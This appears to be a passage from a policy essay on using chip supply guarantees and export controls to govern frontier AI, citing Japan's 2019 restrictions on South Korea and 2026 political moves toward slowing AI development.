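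In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three materials used to make chips and displays. The South Korean government paid for domestic substitutes, and the country's chipmakers soon bought far less Japanese hydrogen fluoride, a chemical for etching and cleaning wafers. They still relied largely on Japan for the most advanced photoresist. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, but the new suppliers stayed in business. Buyers threatened with export restrictions replace the imports they can, but they may be able to replace very little at the hardest stages of chip production for a decade.

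The best answer to the complaint is to guarantee chips to every country that keeps the rules. A government that is sure of its supply has less reason to pay for inferior domestic chips. The guarantee could be small. Giving each of twenty national programs enough computing power for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take 580,000 H100-equivalents in total. That is a little over 1 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2026, and the chips would cost about $10 billion at the Super Micro price.

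Supplier governments would find it harder to convince compliant countries that their chip supply is guaranteed. The January rule on sales to China puts American customers first whenever chips are scarce, and other buyers may expect to come after them too. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their supply for reasons unrelated to their compliance. Stockpiled chips would be out of date within a few years, so the equivalent would have to be computing capacity that an international body rents out and keeps renewing. The body could cut off a violator at once, and a supplier state could not cut off a compliant customer over a tariff dispute.

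Someone other than the suppliers would also have to judge compliance, a task Belfield gives to an international agency. If Washington alone judged it, other countries would trust the guarantee about as much as they trusted the next American president. The guarantee would also do little for a government that wants its own model for prestige or military secrecy, because losing access is not its main worry. The agreement would have to restrain such a government by refusing to supply it with chips.

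### Signs of will in 2026

More people with influence over AI asked for a slowdown in 2026 than in any earlier year. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. Such tools might well include ways to measure or limit compute, so the letter could lead to work on chips, but it does not commit any supplier government to blocking chip sales.

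Amodei, who opposes a general pause, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require developers of frontier models to assess the models' risks, allow outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

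These measures apply to laboratories, so the US government could enforce them all without restricting chip sales. They would still help chip control by giving the government the legal power to stop an American training run, which is part of what chip control lacks. It is doubtful that the government wants that power. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves.

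Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither agreement limits training or chip supply.

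Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the Shenzhen meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. BIS had published its restrictions on remote access on the day Trump left for Asia. A shared limit enforced through chips would need both governments to take part. The safety channel gives them somewhere to negotiate one, but they are still arguing over which chips China may buy.
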